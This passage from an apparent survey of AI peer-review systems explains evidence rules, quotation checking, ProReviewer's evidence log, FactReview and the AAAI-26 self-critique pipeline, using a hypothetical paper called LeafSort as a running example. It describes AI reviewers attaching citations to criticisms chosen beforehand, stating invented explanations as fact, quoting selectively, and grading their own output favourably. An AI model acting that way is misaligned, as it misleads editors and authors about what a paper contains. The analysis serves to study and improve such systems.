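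The column for false claims bears more directly on truth, and ReviewGrounder does not have the best score on it. Li and colleagues write that it beats every baseline on every dimension, but in their own table GPT-4.1 made fewer false claims, as did AI Scientist running on GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that a vague review contains less that can be false. Grounding did improve on the draft, raising the score for false claims from −0.51 for the drafter alone to −0.11 for the full system on about 1,700 papers from other conferences.

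It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the rules. The drafter has 14 billion parameters and the model that corrects it has 120 billion, and the main comparison does not include GPT-OSS-120B reviewing a paper in a single step. When Li and colleagues kept the pipeline but used the much smaller Qwen3-8B for every step after the draft, the score for evidence-based critique fell from 1.48 to 0.15, and the total score fell below that of GPT-4.1 on its own.

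The other ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the literature searcher or the insight miner lowered the total by only about 0.1, and removing the result analyzer lowered it by 0.75. In a further test on 500 papers, replacing one supporting module at a time with Qwen3-8B left evidence-based critique between 1.37 and 1.43, compared with 1.48 for the full system. Most of the anchoring probably happens in the final step, where the large model has the whole paper and the anchor rule, but no ablation removed the rule itself.

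The scores may also be biased towards GPT-OSS-120B's own way of writing, because the model writes the checklists, grounds the reviews and grades them. Li and colleagues asked human experts to rate ReviewGrounder's reviews of 120 papers, and the experts' overall scores correlated well with the automatic ones (0.90 out of a maximum of 1). That check covers only ReviewGrounder's reviews, so it doesn't test whether the grader scores other systems fairly.

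Anchoring a review to the paper also helps little when the paper itself is wrong. Li and colleagues planted fabricated claims, such as fake record results, in 100 papers. ReviewGrounder's score for false claims fell from −0.17 to −0.41.

### Counting references to the paper

Fichtl and colleagues gave three models the same evidence rule, so the models' compliance can be compared. The prompt told them to cite evidence by section, figure or table and allowed short quotations. The table shows the average number of references in a review of an ICLR paper and the average review length. The last column adds up the four kinds of reference and adjusts for length.

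| Reviewer | Figures | Tables | Sections | Equations | Words | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 42.0 | 6.7 | 3,447 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 2,579 | 11.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,893 | 0.2 |
| Human | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 454 | 2.9 |

Length explains only part of the gap between GPT-5 and the human reviewers. Llama 4 Scout was given the rule but almost never followed it. GPT-5 followed it extensively but exceeded the same prompt's limit of 2,000 words per review, although it wrote each field separately and may not have kept track of the total.

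The number for human reviews is probably too low. Fichtl and colleagues counted the words "Figure", "Table", "Section" and "Equation" followed by a digit. If they matched only this pattern, they missed "Fig. 3", line numbers and phrases such as "the second experiment".

These counts measure compliance, not whether the criticisms are true. If a model adds "(Section 4, Table 1)" to the tuning criticism of LeafSort, the count rises by two, but the criticism is still false. The counts also include references to the wrong table and references attached to praise. They leave out correct criticisms that describe their evidence in words without an explicit reference.

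Fichtl and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the reviews and told it that well-supported arguments should be correct as well as grounded. On a five-point scale for evidence support, it gave every one of GPT-5's own reviews a 5. The human reviews of ICLR papers averaged 2.5 and Llama's averaged 2.4. Since GPT-5 rated human experts about the same as Llama, a model known for generic criticism, its scores may reflect visible citations, and it may also be biased toward its own writing.

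### Whether the criticism rests on the citation

A model can accurately cite a passage that played no part in its judgement. It may settle on a criticism because reviewers often make it, then search the paper for a passage that fits. This may not matter to the authors, since a correct criticism with a relevant quotation is useful however the model arrived at it. But it can mislead an editor who takes citations as a sign that the reviewer reasoned from the paper.

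The order of work in published systems allows a model to choose a criticism first and find evidence for it afterwards. The to-do list in the prompt of *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has the model read the paper and draft possible criticisms, then inspect the code, search the literature, check that each criticism is correct and finally write the review, including the quotations. ReviewGrounder's drafter writes its criticisms with no anchors required, and later steps add them. In any particular case, though, the model may have noticed a passage while reading and built the criticism on it, and the finished review would look the same.

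A model asked to support a criticism tends to find support and can overlook evidence against it. When looking for evidence for the tuning criticism, it will stop at "We report accuracy on the test images" and may never consider the sentence about validation images. ReviewGrounder partly guards against this by requiring its miner and analyzer to also list statements that the paper contradicts.

To separate the two cases, someone could change the Garden result from 87.9 to 89.0, so that LeafSort gains on every dataset, and ask the model for another review. If the model still reports a loss on Garden, it did not base that criticism on the table. Deleting the cited passage is a weaker test, because the model may have relied on other passages containing the same information.

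### What the rules add

The direct way to measure the effect of an evidence rule is to have one model review the same papers with and without it, and have experts judge the criticisms without knowing which reviews were written under the rule. None of the studies above did this. Akella and colleagues kept their ban in every condition, Fichtl and colleagues gave all their models the same rule, and the *Nature*-family study used a single prompt.

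Yue and colleagues come closest, with two comparisons. In the first, they gave 300 papers to several systems and measured how often each accepted a claim that annotators had found flawed or doubtful. With a single request, GPT-5.5 accepted 29.6% of these claims and identified 43.7% as problematic. ReviewGrounder, running on the same model, accepted 20.7% and identified 61.3% as problematic. This is evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but the pipeline adds literature search and several extra passes over the paper as well as evidence rules. Part of the drop in acceptance also comes from the scoring, which counts a claim as unverified if ReviewGrounder's report never mentions it. In addition, the comparison measures how often a reviewer overlooks faults, whereas evidence rules mainly aim to stop it from inventing them.

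The second comparison tests how reliably a model follows written rules. FactReview collects evidence for each claim, and a program applies fixed rules to decide whether the claim is supported. Yue and colleagues kept the claims and evidence the same but had a language model make the decision, with the complete rules in its instructions. The share of flawed or doubtful claims accepted as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. These rules were for weighing evidence, not citing it, but the result suggests that a model applies rules in its prompt less reliably than a program does.

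## Checking quotations and claims of absence by program

A program can enforce part of an evidence rule exactly, because finding out whether a quotation appears in a paper only requires comparing two pieces of text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the quotation from the review. This is easy if the model had to put quotations in a field of their own, and error-prone if they are scattered through prose.
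2. Normalise the quotation and the paper's text in the same way. The program ignores capitals, reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, straightens curly quotation marks and rejoins words that the PDF split at the end of a line.
3. Search for the quotation in the whole paper, including appendices and supplementary files.
4. Check its length. The phrase "on the test images" occurs in thousands of papers, so finding it in this one proves little.
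5. Keep the criticism if the quotation passes. Otherwise downgrade it, for instance to a question, or delete it.

The last step is a policy choice that depends on which mistake is worse. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for earlier papers that undercut a submission's claims to be new. If the model decides that an earlier paper undercuts a claim, it must quote both papers. The program removes any quotation it can't find, and if no verified evidence is left, it changes the judgement to "cannot refute". This will let some unoriginal claims through, which the researchers accept because they think a false accusation does authors more harm. Other systems are stricter and reject any review point that cites no entry in a log of evidence.

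### The manuscript check

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, applied such a rule to reviews written by humans. They mainly aimed to build a checklist of common criticisms, so that a paper's outcome would depend less on which reviewers it got. They also checked whether the criticisms in past reviews were right, using 101 papers from NeurIPS 2021.

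A language model first splits each review into separate claims and rewrites each claim as a statement that is true or false of the paper. The ablation criticism of LeafSort would become "The paper reports an ablation of the edge filter." A checker, xAI's model Grok 4.5, then receives the reviewer's sentence, the rewritten statement and the full paper, and chooses one of five verdicts:

- **Refuted:** the paper contains what the reviewer called missing, or contradicts the reviewer. The checker must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program looks for the quotation and downgrades the verdict if it isn't there.
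- **Valid:** the paper really does lack what the reviewer said it lacks. The checker must list at least three terms it searched for, such as synonyms, abbreviations or section names.
- **Partial:** the paper has related material but no full answer. A bad explanation counts as partial, not as a refutation.
- **Out of scope:** the paper's text can't settle the matter.
- **Unclear:** the checker can't tell, which is also the verdict it must give when unsure.

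The checker quotes the paper to refute a criticism, whereas most reviewing systems quote it to support one. In a typical case, a reviewer expressed surprise that a paper did not mention de Haan and colleagues' work on imitation learning, and the checker found a sentence in the paper that begins "de Haan et al. (2019) explore the case".

Checking the three criticisms of LeafSort would give the following results, assuming the sentence in Appendix B reads "Accuracy on Meadow falls from 84.2 to 81.9 without the filter."

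| Criticism | True? | Best passage against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | No | "We chose all settings on validation images kept apart from the test images" (13 words) | Refuted |
| Ablation | No | "Accuracy on Meadow falls from 84.2 to 81.9 without the filter" (11 words) | Refuted |
| Garden | Yes | None | Partial or unclear |

The only true criticism gets the least definite verdict because the check reserves "valid" for claims that something is missing from the paper. A search can confirm such a claim, but it can't confirm that a number in a table contradicts the abstract. Liu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their check therefore undercounts correct criticisms.

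A careless checker might try to refute the Garden criticism by quoting the abstract's sentence "LeafSort improves accuracy on all four datasets." The program's length rule would reject this quotation because it has only seven words, but a slightly longer sentence making the same claim would pass.

### Searching for something that is not there

The verdict on the ablation criticism depends on the search terms. The LeafSort paper never uses the word "ablation", so a checker that searched for "ablation", "ablation study" and "ablated" would find nothing, satisfy the rule and wrongly call the criticism valid. Searching for "edge filter" or "without the filter" would lead it to the ablation in Appendix B. Using three terms helps only if they describe the supposedly missing content in different ways.

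The rule for claims of absence is also weaker than the one for quotations. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe an automatic check of the quotation but not of the search, so the model both chooses the search terms and reports that they turned up nothing. A program could easily run the searches and show the editor every passage it found, but the check would still depend on someone choosing good terms.

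A model's general impression that a paper lacks something may be unreliable. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can detect text left out of a document. The models of the time did poorly, and they did worse when less was missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially, but a paper that omits an ablation has no placeholder for it. Newer models may do better.

A prompt in *ActReview* (2026) adds a step before the search, in which the model checks whether the paper makes a claim for which the missing content would matter. A missing analysis of speed, for example, counts as a weakness only if the paper claims to be fast or to work at a large scale. If the paper makes such a claim, the model must search everything, including the appendices, implementation details and supplementary results, and may report the weakness only if the content is missing or inadequate everywhere.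 The added check would also remove some criticisms that are true but pointless.

### Why faithful quotations fail to match

A PDF stores characters and their positions on the page, not sentences. Software that extracts the text can put a hyphen or a space in the middle of a word, return the letters "fi" as one joined character, or place a citation number inside a sentence. A model's correct quotation of the passage will then fail an exact comparison with the extracted text.

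Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS*, tested how well software could locate 18,580 quotations from 1,020 chemistry papers. The ordinary search function of a PDF library located 43.6% of them. Their method located 92.6%, and people who inspected the highlighted passages judged 91.9% of the quotations to be marked exactly right. Most of the gain came from normalising the text, which included unifying different kinds of dashes, repairing damaged characters and removing separators that exist only for layout. The method also rejoins a word split at the end of a line if the pieces form a word, but keeps the hyphen in names such as "ZSM-5".

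If the exact search still fails, the method looks for the most similar passage. It scores each candidate as

*c* / max(*m*, *n*)

where *m* is the number of words in the quotation, *n* is the number in the candidate passage, and *c* is the largest number of words that occur in both in the same order. It accepts the best candidate if the score is at least 0.8.

That tolerance suits highlighting a passage that is known to exist, but it is risky for testing whether a review quotes honestly. Suppose a review quotes LeafSort's abstract as "LeafSort improves accuracy on all three datasets." Six of the seven words match, so the score is 0.86 and the altered quotation passes. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also use approximate matching, with a different formula and a threshold of 0.6. A program that tolerates small differences should at least require numbers and words like "not" to match exactly.

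Another approach is to compare meanings by converting both texts into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts are about similar things. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, rejected this for checking quotations because an invented sentence on the right topic would pass. They instead compared the normalised texts and, if the quotation wasn't found, compared them again with all spaces removed. Between 70.0% and 84.5% of the quotations from eight models passed this test. Some quotations may have failed because the text was damaged during extraction, so the failure rates aren't necessarily rates of invention.

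Equations and tables are even harder to check. Software does not reliably extract subscripts, matrices and symbols from a PDF, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues warn that their system cannot tell whether two formulas are equivalent. Their system also does not analyse tables or figures. Software might read the LeafSort results table column by column, so that a search for "Garden 88.3 87.9" finds nothing although all three items are in the paper. The search would miss the best evidence for the Garden criticism, which depends on that row. If the authors submit the table in a form that preserves rows and columns, a program can look up the cells instead.

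A failed match can mean that the model invented the quotation or that the page was badly extracted, so deleting the criticism immediately is too crude. It is better for the program to search the same text that the model read, ask the model once to copy the passage again, and send a person any quotation that still fails to match.

### What a match leaves open

Strong models now copy text accurately when the source is clean. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and were asked to quote the guidelines for every claim. For 11 of the models, at least 94% of the quotations passed a check that allowed small formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. For the other three, which were smaller, 66% to 79% passed.

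A genuine quotation often did not support the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to a model that agreed well with two human annotators. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation did not mention the timing. Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little rather than invented claims. When the researchers had a model look for further evidence in the sections that Opus 5 had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. The claims came from medical answers rather than peer reviews, and a criticism is usually harder to support than a statement of what a guideline recommends.

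A quotation that matches the paper's text can still mislead in at least three ways. It can be irrelevant, like "We report accuracy on the test images" as support for the tuning criticism. It can be out of context, for example if the authors are describing an earlier method's failure and the review presents the sentence as an admission about their own method. Or it can stop before a qualification. Suppose the LeafSort paper also contained the sentence "The edge filter makes predictions worse on blurred photographs unless the photographs are sharpened first." A review could quote the first nine words, which would pass an eight-word minimum but misrepresent the authors.

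Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would prevent a review from leaving out a qualification in the same sentence. Liu, Guo and colleagues required this in a later experiment where models wrote reviews. A review could still leave out a qualification in the next sentence, so an editor should also see the surrounding text.

Changing the minimum length doesn't solve the problem either. The abstract's sentence supports the true Garden criticism and the sentence about test images doesn't support the false tuning criticism, but both have seven words, so any minimum accepts both or rejects both. A person, or a detector trained for the purpose, has to decide which sentence supports its criticism.

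Attaching a quotation to every criticism does not keep false criticisms out of a review. OpenAIReview, an open-source system, attaches a quoted passage to every comment. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied its public version in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* and found that users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. Users complained most often about false positives and nitpicks.

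### How often papers refuted their human reviewers

Human reviewers also make false criticisms. Liu, Guo and colleagues checked 5,527 concrete criticisms, meaning facts or requests that the reviewed paper could settle. The checker found that the paper contradicted 18.2% of them (95% interval 16.3 to 20.2) and upheld 34.1%. The remaining 48% or so received one of the three indefinite verdicts.

The 18.2% could be too high, because the check used the final published version of each paper, not the version the reviewers saw. Authors often add a missing baseline or citation after a reviewer asks for it, and the check would then count a valid request as false. The effect could be large, since 89.1% of the refuted claims depended on something being missing from the paper. The submitted versions were not available, so it is unknown how many of these claims were true when the reviewers made them.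 All the papers had also been accepted, and the rate for rejected papers may differ.

It could also be too low. The checker had to produce a quotation before marking a criticism false, so a false criticism that no single passage contradicts would get an indefinite verdict.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested Grok 4.5's judgment by taking 25 sentences from one paper and turning each into a complaint that the paper omits that point. The checker should refute the complaint for that paper and uphold it for an unrelated one, and it did so in 48 of 50 cases. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test is much easier than the real task, because the first paper always contained the refuting sentence almost word for word and the other paper was about something else. Real reviewers complain about things that a paper does only partly or under another name.

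Even a rough check of this kind would give editors information that the reviews don't. Two separate committees reviewed each paper, and the checker refuted criticisms that both committees raised about as often as those that only one raised. The area chairs didn't filter out the false criticisms either. About 5% of the issues that only one reviewer raised reached the area chair's decision note, whether the checker had upheld or refuted them.

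## Building the review from an evidence log

Some newer systems have the model collect evidence before it writes criticism. As it reads the paper, the model keeps an evidence log, a structured record of what it found and where, and the review may contain only points that cite the log. A model that only has to quote the paper can still choose its criticism first and look for a quotation afterwards. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, groups ProReviewer, DeepReviewer 2.0 and EGTR-Review together because readers can inspect their evidence and intermediate judgements. Inspection helps only if the log is accurate, and Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) measured the accuracy of their log in *ProReviewer*.

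### How ProReviewer reads a paper

ProReviewer treats reviewing as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action based only on the current state and then receives a new state. Here the state consists of the passage the model has just retrieved, the log so far, and the paper's table of contents. The model never sees the whole paper at once, so it can use information from an earlier section only if it recorded that information in the log or rereads the section.

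At each step the model updates the log and either reads a section by name, searches the paper for keywords (to find a table, for example), or finishes. A review takes about 20 steps on average. If the model runs out of steps before finishing, the system discards the review.

The table of contents would help with the ablation criticism of LeafSort. The heading "Effect of the edge filter" stays in view at every step, so the model has a good chance of opening Appendix B even if its keyword searches miss the ablation.

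The log has three types of entry:

| Entry | What it records | Possible statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement by the authors, with its section | To be verified, supported, weak, invalid |
| Question | A doubt that arose during reading | Open, partially answered, resolved |
| Note | The model's own observation or plan | None |

The instructions require every entry to name something concrete, such as Table 2 or Equation 3. When the model changes a claim's status, it must give a reason.

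The model builds an outline alongside these entries, and the finished outline becomes the review. Each strength or weakness in the outline must cite log entries by number, such as C1 or Q2, and the system rejects any point without a valid reference. Because the system enforces this rule, the model can't ignore it the way it might ignore an instruction in its prompt. But a valid reference only shows that the entry exists, not that it is true or supports the point.

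### One criticism from first reading to final sentence

Fang and colleagues illustrate the process with a paper whose authors claim that their method is robust but test it on only one domain, meaning one kind of data. Under ProReviewer's rules, the criticism could develop like this:

1. The model reads the introduction and logs claim C1, "The method is robust", with the status "to be verified".
2. It logs question Q1, "On which domains did the authors test the method?", as open.
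3. It reads the experiments section, finds tests on one domain, and searches the rest of the paper for others.
4. It finds none. It logs note N1, that all the tests use one domain, marks Q1 as resolved and changes C1 to "weak".
5. It adds a weakness to the outline, "The authors claim robustness but test only one domain", and cites C1, Q1 and N1.

"Weak" is the right status because the tests don't contradict the claim. They just cover too little to support it.

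In one published run, ProReviewer reviewed Surf3R, which presents a method for reconstructing 3D surfaces from photographs and claims to handle a whole scene in under 10 seconds. ProReviewer logged this claim at its first step and noted that the abstract gave neither the hardware nor the number of photographs. It later searched for "10 seconds", "GPU" and "inference time", and found only the hardware used for training. It then marked the claim "invalid", although missing details don't make a claim false. The final review was more careful and objected only that the paper left out these details.

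That objection is an absence claim, and the record of the run shows which searches it rests on. This improves on the manuscript check by Liu, Guo and colleagues, which accepted the model's own report that its searches had found nothing. But ProReviewer's instructions also say that the model may treat several failed searches as a weakness in themselves, which is a stronger criticism than asking the authors a question. The model reads only text, so information that appears only in a figure will look absent.

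### What the training rewards

ProReviewer runs on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which Fang and colleagues trained in two stages. For the first stage, a much larger model read a paper and a human review of it, then wrote a sequence of reading steps and log entries that could have led to that review. Qwen3-8B then learned to imitate these sequences, which covered 1,485 papers submitted to ICLR 2025.

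The larger model already had the criticisms when it looked for evidence to support them. ProReviewer may therefore have learned to collect support for criticisms it expects to make, a habit that a log should prevent.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces reviews and receives a reward for each. The reward has four terms:

- Validity: whether each step is well formed.
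- Completeness: whether the finished review has all its parts.
- Score alignment: how close the overall score is to the human reviewers' scores.
- Content quality: how another language model rates the review's technical depth and grounding.

Fang and colleagues began training with the first three terms, giving score alignment double weight. They then added content quality at double weight and gave the other terms single weight. This scheme produced slightly better reviews than equal weights did (0.57 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1).

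No scoring term rewards a criticism for being true. Fang and colleagues' scoring guide gives a review full marks for grounding if a reader can tell which part of the paper it addresses and what the issue is, so a false criticism with a section number can score very well.

### How accurate the log is

To test whether the criticisms hold up, two expert reviewers checked reviews against the papers. They examined 120 points, which cited 172 log entries. The points came from reviews of 30 different papers, four per review, split evenly between strengths and weaknesses. The experts judged whether the cited entries directly supported each point and whether each entry accurately reflected the paper.

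The log supported 98.3% of the review points, and 87.2% of the log entries were faithful to the paper. Both conditions held for 101 of the 120 points (84.2%). Of the 19 that failed, at least 17 failed because the log was wrong about the paper, and at most two because the review went beyond the log.

Questions were the least reliable entries. Of the 34 cited questions, 79.4% were faithful, compared with 88.9% of the 126 claims. This is probably because the model writes the answer to a resolved question itself, while a claim mostly restates the paper.

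Revising the log did more good than harm. The model updated 86.9% of the cited claims and questions at least once. Fang and colleagues checked 30 updated entries by hand, including all 17 in which the model had reversed an earlier verdict, and found 26 of the 30 faithful in their final form. In one of the other four, the model answered a question by citing a table that does not exist, an error a program could easily catch.

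The 84.2% is a good result for such a small model, but it doesn't measure how many criticisms are correct and worth making. Half of the audited points were strengths, which are easier to support because the authors have usually made the case already, and the published figures don't separate strengths from weaknesses. A weakness can also pass both tests by repeating a limitation the authors admit. For example, one weakness that passed was that a method for speeding up language models gets worse on very long texts, and that the remedy requires extra training. The authors had reported both the problem and the remedy.

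The audit also covers only entries that a review cites. If the model swapped the two numbers in the Garden row of LeafSort's table, the log would show a gain on all four datasets, and the Garden criticism would never appear. An audit of finished points can't find that kind of error. A review can also leave out a fault that the log contains.

### Misread tables and added explanations

Fang and colleagues give examples of two ways an entry can go wrong. In the first, the model read a number from the wrong row of a table. The paper under review was about filling gaps in physical data, and the table listed the errors of several versions of its method. In one test, the error was 0.5336 for the version that used 70% of the data, 0.5251 for the version that used 90%, and 0.7023 for an older method. The log gave 0.5251 as the result for the 70% version. The review used this entry to praise the new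 method for beating the older one. That was still true, but the mistake hid that the 90% version had done slightly better than the 70% version. The printed entry still has the status "to be verified", so the reference rule evidently lets a review cite an entry that the model has not finished checking.

In the second example, the reviewing model added an explanation for why removing 90% of a language model's parameters had reduced its computation by only 38%. It wrote in the log that attention layers, which the method leaves intact, account for most of the remaining computation, and cited Section 4.2 and a figure. The section reports the trade-off but doesn't establish the cause. In the review, the reviewing model then stated the explanation as a fact and used it to criticise the method. An editor is unlikely to question such a plausible explanation, particularly when it comes with a section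 number.

Reading the paper is the step most prone to error. Writing the review from the log is easy because the model only has to restate entries that it wrote and still has in view. To write the log, it has to match the right row with the right column in extracted text and record results without adding its own explanations for them. Once it moves on, it no longer has the passage in view, so later steps depend on the entry even if it is wrong. Most entries are also paraphrases, so a program can't check them by searching the paper for the text, as it could with quotations. Requiring each entry to include the exact sentence or table cell would make misread numbers much easier to catch, but not added explanations.

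### What the log contributes

Fang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of ProReviewer on papers from ICLR 2026. One kept the step-by-step reading but replaced the log with free-form written reasoning. The other wrote the review in a single pass. Three language models scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Version | Grounding | Technical depth | Actionability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
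| Full system | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Step by step, no log | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Single pass | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Without the log, grounding fell from 0.64 to 0.26, well below the score for a single pass. Reading in steps therefore lowered grounding unless the model kept a structured record. This is probably because a model that sees one section at a time loses what it does not write down, while a model that reads the whole paper at once can still refer to all of it. Formatting errors do not explain the drop, because at least 98% of the reviews from every version had the required format.

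These scores measure how specific a review is, not whether it is right. The expert audit covered only the full system, so there is no measurement of how many false statements the log prevents. Five experienced human reviewers also preferred ProReviewer's grounding to that of four other systems in 74% to 95% of comparisons. Their guidelines similarly defined grounding as references to specific parts of the paper with a clear issue.

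*TreeReview* keeps a different kind of record, a tree of questions and answers. It adds follow-up questions where a part of the paper needs a closer look, and its trees averaged 85 questions for shorter papers and 102 for longer ones. When Fang and colleagues ran TreeReview on a model with 397 billion parameters, its average score was 0.55, close to ProReviewer's 0.57. On grounding alone, the three judges' scores average 0.66 for TreeReview and 0.64 for ProReviewer. So a log isn't the only way to get specific criticisms.

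ProReviewer's advantage is its cost. It processes about 135,000 tokens (word pieces) per paper, for less than one cent at public prices, while the question tree on the large model processes about 550,000, for about 50 cents. ProReviewer's model is also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the model card for UKPLab's *ProReviewer-8B* lists the permissive MIT licence. A journal that forbids reviewers to upload manuscripts could run it on its own computers.

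### DeepReviewer 2.0

*DeepReviewer 2.0* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a more rigid order than ProReviewer, which decides what to inspect next at every step. It first uses only the manuscript to build a ledger of the paper's claims, the evidence for them and the risks, and it draws up an agenda of points to verify. It then searches for further material, following the agenda, and writes criticisms that it attaches to specific places in the paper. The system exports the review only once the review meets minimum requirements for traceability and coverage.

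Limiting the ledger to the manuscript keeps statements from other papers out of the record of what this one contains. An agenda also lets a reader see what the system meant to check. But a plan made early may not suit a problem found late, which is the argument for ProReviewer's flexible order.

Weng and colleagues tested the system on 134 ICLR 2025 submissions, using a model with 196 billion parameters and no special training. The system covered 37.26% of major issues under a strict measure, compared with 23.57% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its reviews also won 71.63% of blind comparisons with a human committee's reviews. Neither result measures how often the ledger misreads a paper, as an audit like ProReviewer's would, because coverage is a form of recall and a preference can reflect many qualities.

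The export gate may also be weaker in practice than in the design. In the public code, ResearAI's *DeepReviewer-v2*, it is off by default. When turned on, it requires fixed minimums, including ten annotations and three literature searches with different queries. Because these are counts, ten vague annotations would meet the annotation minimum.

### FactReview

ProReviewer's log can show that the authors made a claim and cited a table for it, but not that the claim agrees with earlier research or that the code does what the paper describes. Yue and colleagues built FactReview for these wider checks. It organizes its review around the paper's claims rather than a reviewer's criticisms. It lists the claims, then collects evidence from the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code, which it also tries to run.

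The program that judges each claim chooses among four statuses. "Supported" means that the evidence covers the whole claim, and "flawed" that there is a demonstrated error or contradiction. "Questioned" means that a specific concern has evidence behind it but part of the claim remains unresolved. "Unverified" covers everything else. If *m* checks apply to a claim and *n* of them find sufficient support, the standard rule allows "supported" only when

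*n* ≥ ⌈2*m*/3⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A claim with three applicable checks needs two that find sufficient support. An unresolved contradiction blocks the status however many checks succeed, so the results table would prevent the program from accepting LeafSort's claim of a gain on all four datasets.

Yue and colleagues also gave the same 300 papers and instructions to OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent. Codex accepted 15.3% of the flawed or doubtful claims, more than twice FactReview's 6.8%. FactReview also accepted fewer of the sound claims, 77.6% compared with 81.7% for Codex. Under a looser rule, which requires only one successful check, FactReview accepted 84.7% of the sound claims and still only 10.4% of the flawed or doubtful ones. So caution alone doesn't explain FactReview's lead.

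The literature check contributed most. Without it, the share of flawed or doubtful claims that FactReview identified fell by 14.6 percentage points. Getting useful evidence from running code was much harder. After up to three rounds of repairs to things like software versions and file paths, 19 of the 28 papers with code had the necessary resources and a working environment, 14 had at least one completed experiment, and only 8 had a run that gave evidence about a claim. On these 28 papers, leaving out the runs raised the share of bad claims accepted from 6.5% to 8.0%.

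When the code does run, it can reveal faults that no quotation would. One paper described a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran the system twice on the same scene, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district", and found that the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the surfaces both times. It therefore marked the paper's claim of text control as questioned.

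Ten master's and doctoral students then reviewed 36 papers with FactReview's report, with a Codex report, or on their own. They found 9.4 known issues per paper in 24.8 minutes with FactReview, 7.1 in 33.7 minutes with Codex, and 5.6 in 95.6 minutes on their own. The difference in issues found probably overstates FactReview's advantage, because its software proposed the first version of the list of claims behind those issues, though annotators corrected the list and added what it had missed. In a separate comparison, participants used the paper and the evidence to check findings that were not in the human reviews. They accepted 84.6% of FactReview's and 72.9% of Codex's, so a reviewer who copied FactReview's extra findings without checking them would probably pass on a bad one about 15% of the time.

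## A second pass over the draft: self-critique and checks before release

Evidence rules and logs shape a review as the model writes it, but a system can also check the review afterwards. In self-critique, the model compares its draft with the paper, lists the statements that the paper does not support, and rewrites the draft to fix them.

A good self-critique of the LeafSort review would flag the tuning and ablation criticisms as false. The model could then delete the tuning criticism, which has nothing worth keeping, and correct the ablation criticism to "The ablation covers only one of the four datasets," which is true. If it instead softened the tuning criticism to "It is unclear whether the authors tuned the method on the test images," the new sentence would sound more careful but would still be false, because the paper is clear on this point, and the authors would still have to answer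 it.

*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) includes repair instructions that let the model reexamine only the claims that an earlier step flagged. The model must correct a claim that contradicts its source, keep one that the source directly supports, and remove one that it can't verify if it has no grounded replacement. These rules suit descriptions of a source, but in a review the removal rule would also delete true claims that the paper lacks something, because no passage can directly support them.

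### How the AAAI-26 system wrote a review

AAAI's 2026 pilot put every machine-written review through self-critique. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and processed each paper in nine steps:

1. **Conversion:** the system brings all images in the PDF to one resolution and makes a second version of the paper as structured text.
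2. **Story:** the model examines the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the main contribution, and whether the evidence supports them.
3. **Presentation:** it assesses clarity and organisation.
4. **Evaluations:** it inspects baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics, and can run Python code.
5. **Correctness:** it verifies equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python available.
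6. **Significance:** it searches the web for closely related work. Its instructions tell it to use only published papers and to ignore preprints.
7. **Draft:** it combines the findings into a review with a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
8. **Self-critique:** it rereads the draft against the paper and flags unsupported claims, factual problems, and unclear or incomplete citations.
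9. **Final review:** it revises the draft to address the self-critique.

Each of the five stages, from story to significance, received the instructions and results of the earlier stages. Biswas and colleagues withhold the exact prompts so that authors can't write papers that exploit them. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the final step favours deleting a doubtful claim or rewording it.

The system generated the nearly 23,000 reviews in less than 24 hours, for less than $1 per paper, using credits that OpenAI donated. The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the five reviewing stages and inspected the results by hand before continuing. A few papers with unusual graphics formats later needed manual conversion.

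### Why the model read each paper twice

In early tests, the model received only the PDF and misread mathematical notation and table structures, which led to errors in the reviews. Biswas and colleagues therefore added olmOCR, a text-recognition program for PDFs that writes equations in LaTeX and preserves the layout of tables.

The model received both versions in every later step, along with guidance on when to rely on each. Keeping the PDF makes sense because conversion introduces errors and can't convey everything in a figure.

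Self-critique relies on the same converted text and the model's same reading of the page as the draft did. If both garbled a table, the draft would repeat the wrong number, and self-critique would miss it because the draft matched the text. Only a person, or a program that reads the page differently, could catch the error by checking the original page.

### What the organisers checked afterwards

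Once all the reviews were ready, a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, looked for four problems in each:

- information that reveals who the authors are
- offensive language or content
- judgements that may reflect bias, for instance about gender or geography
- missing parts, such as the list of weaknesses

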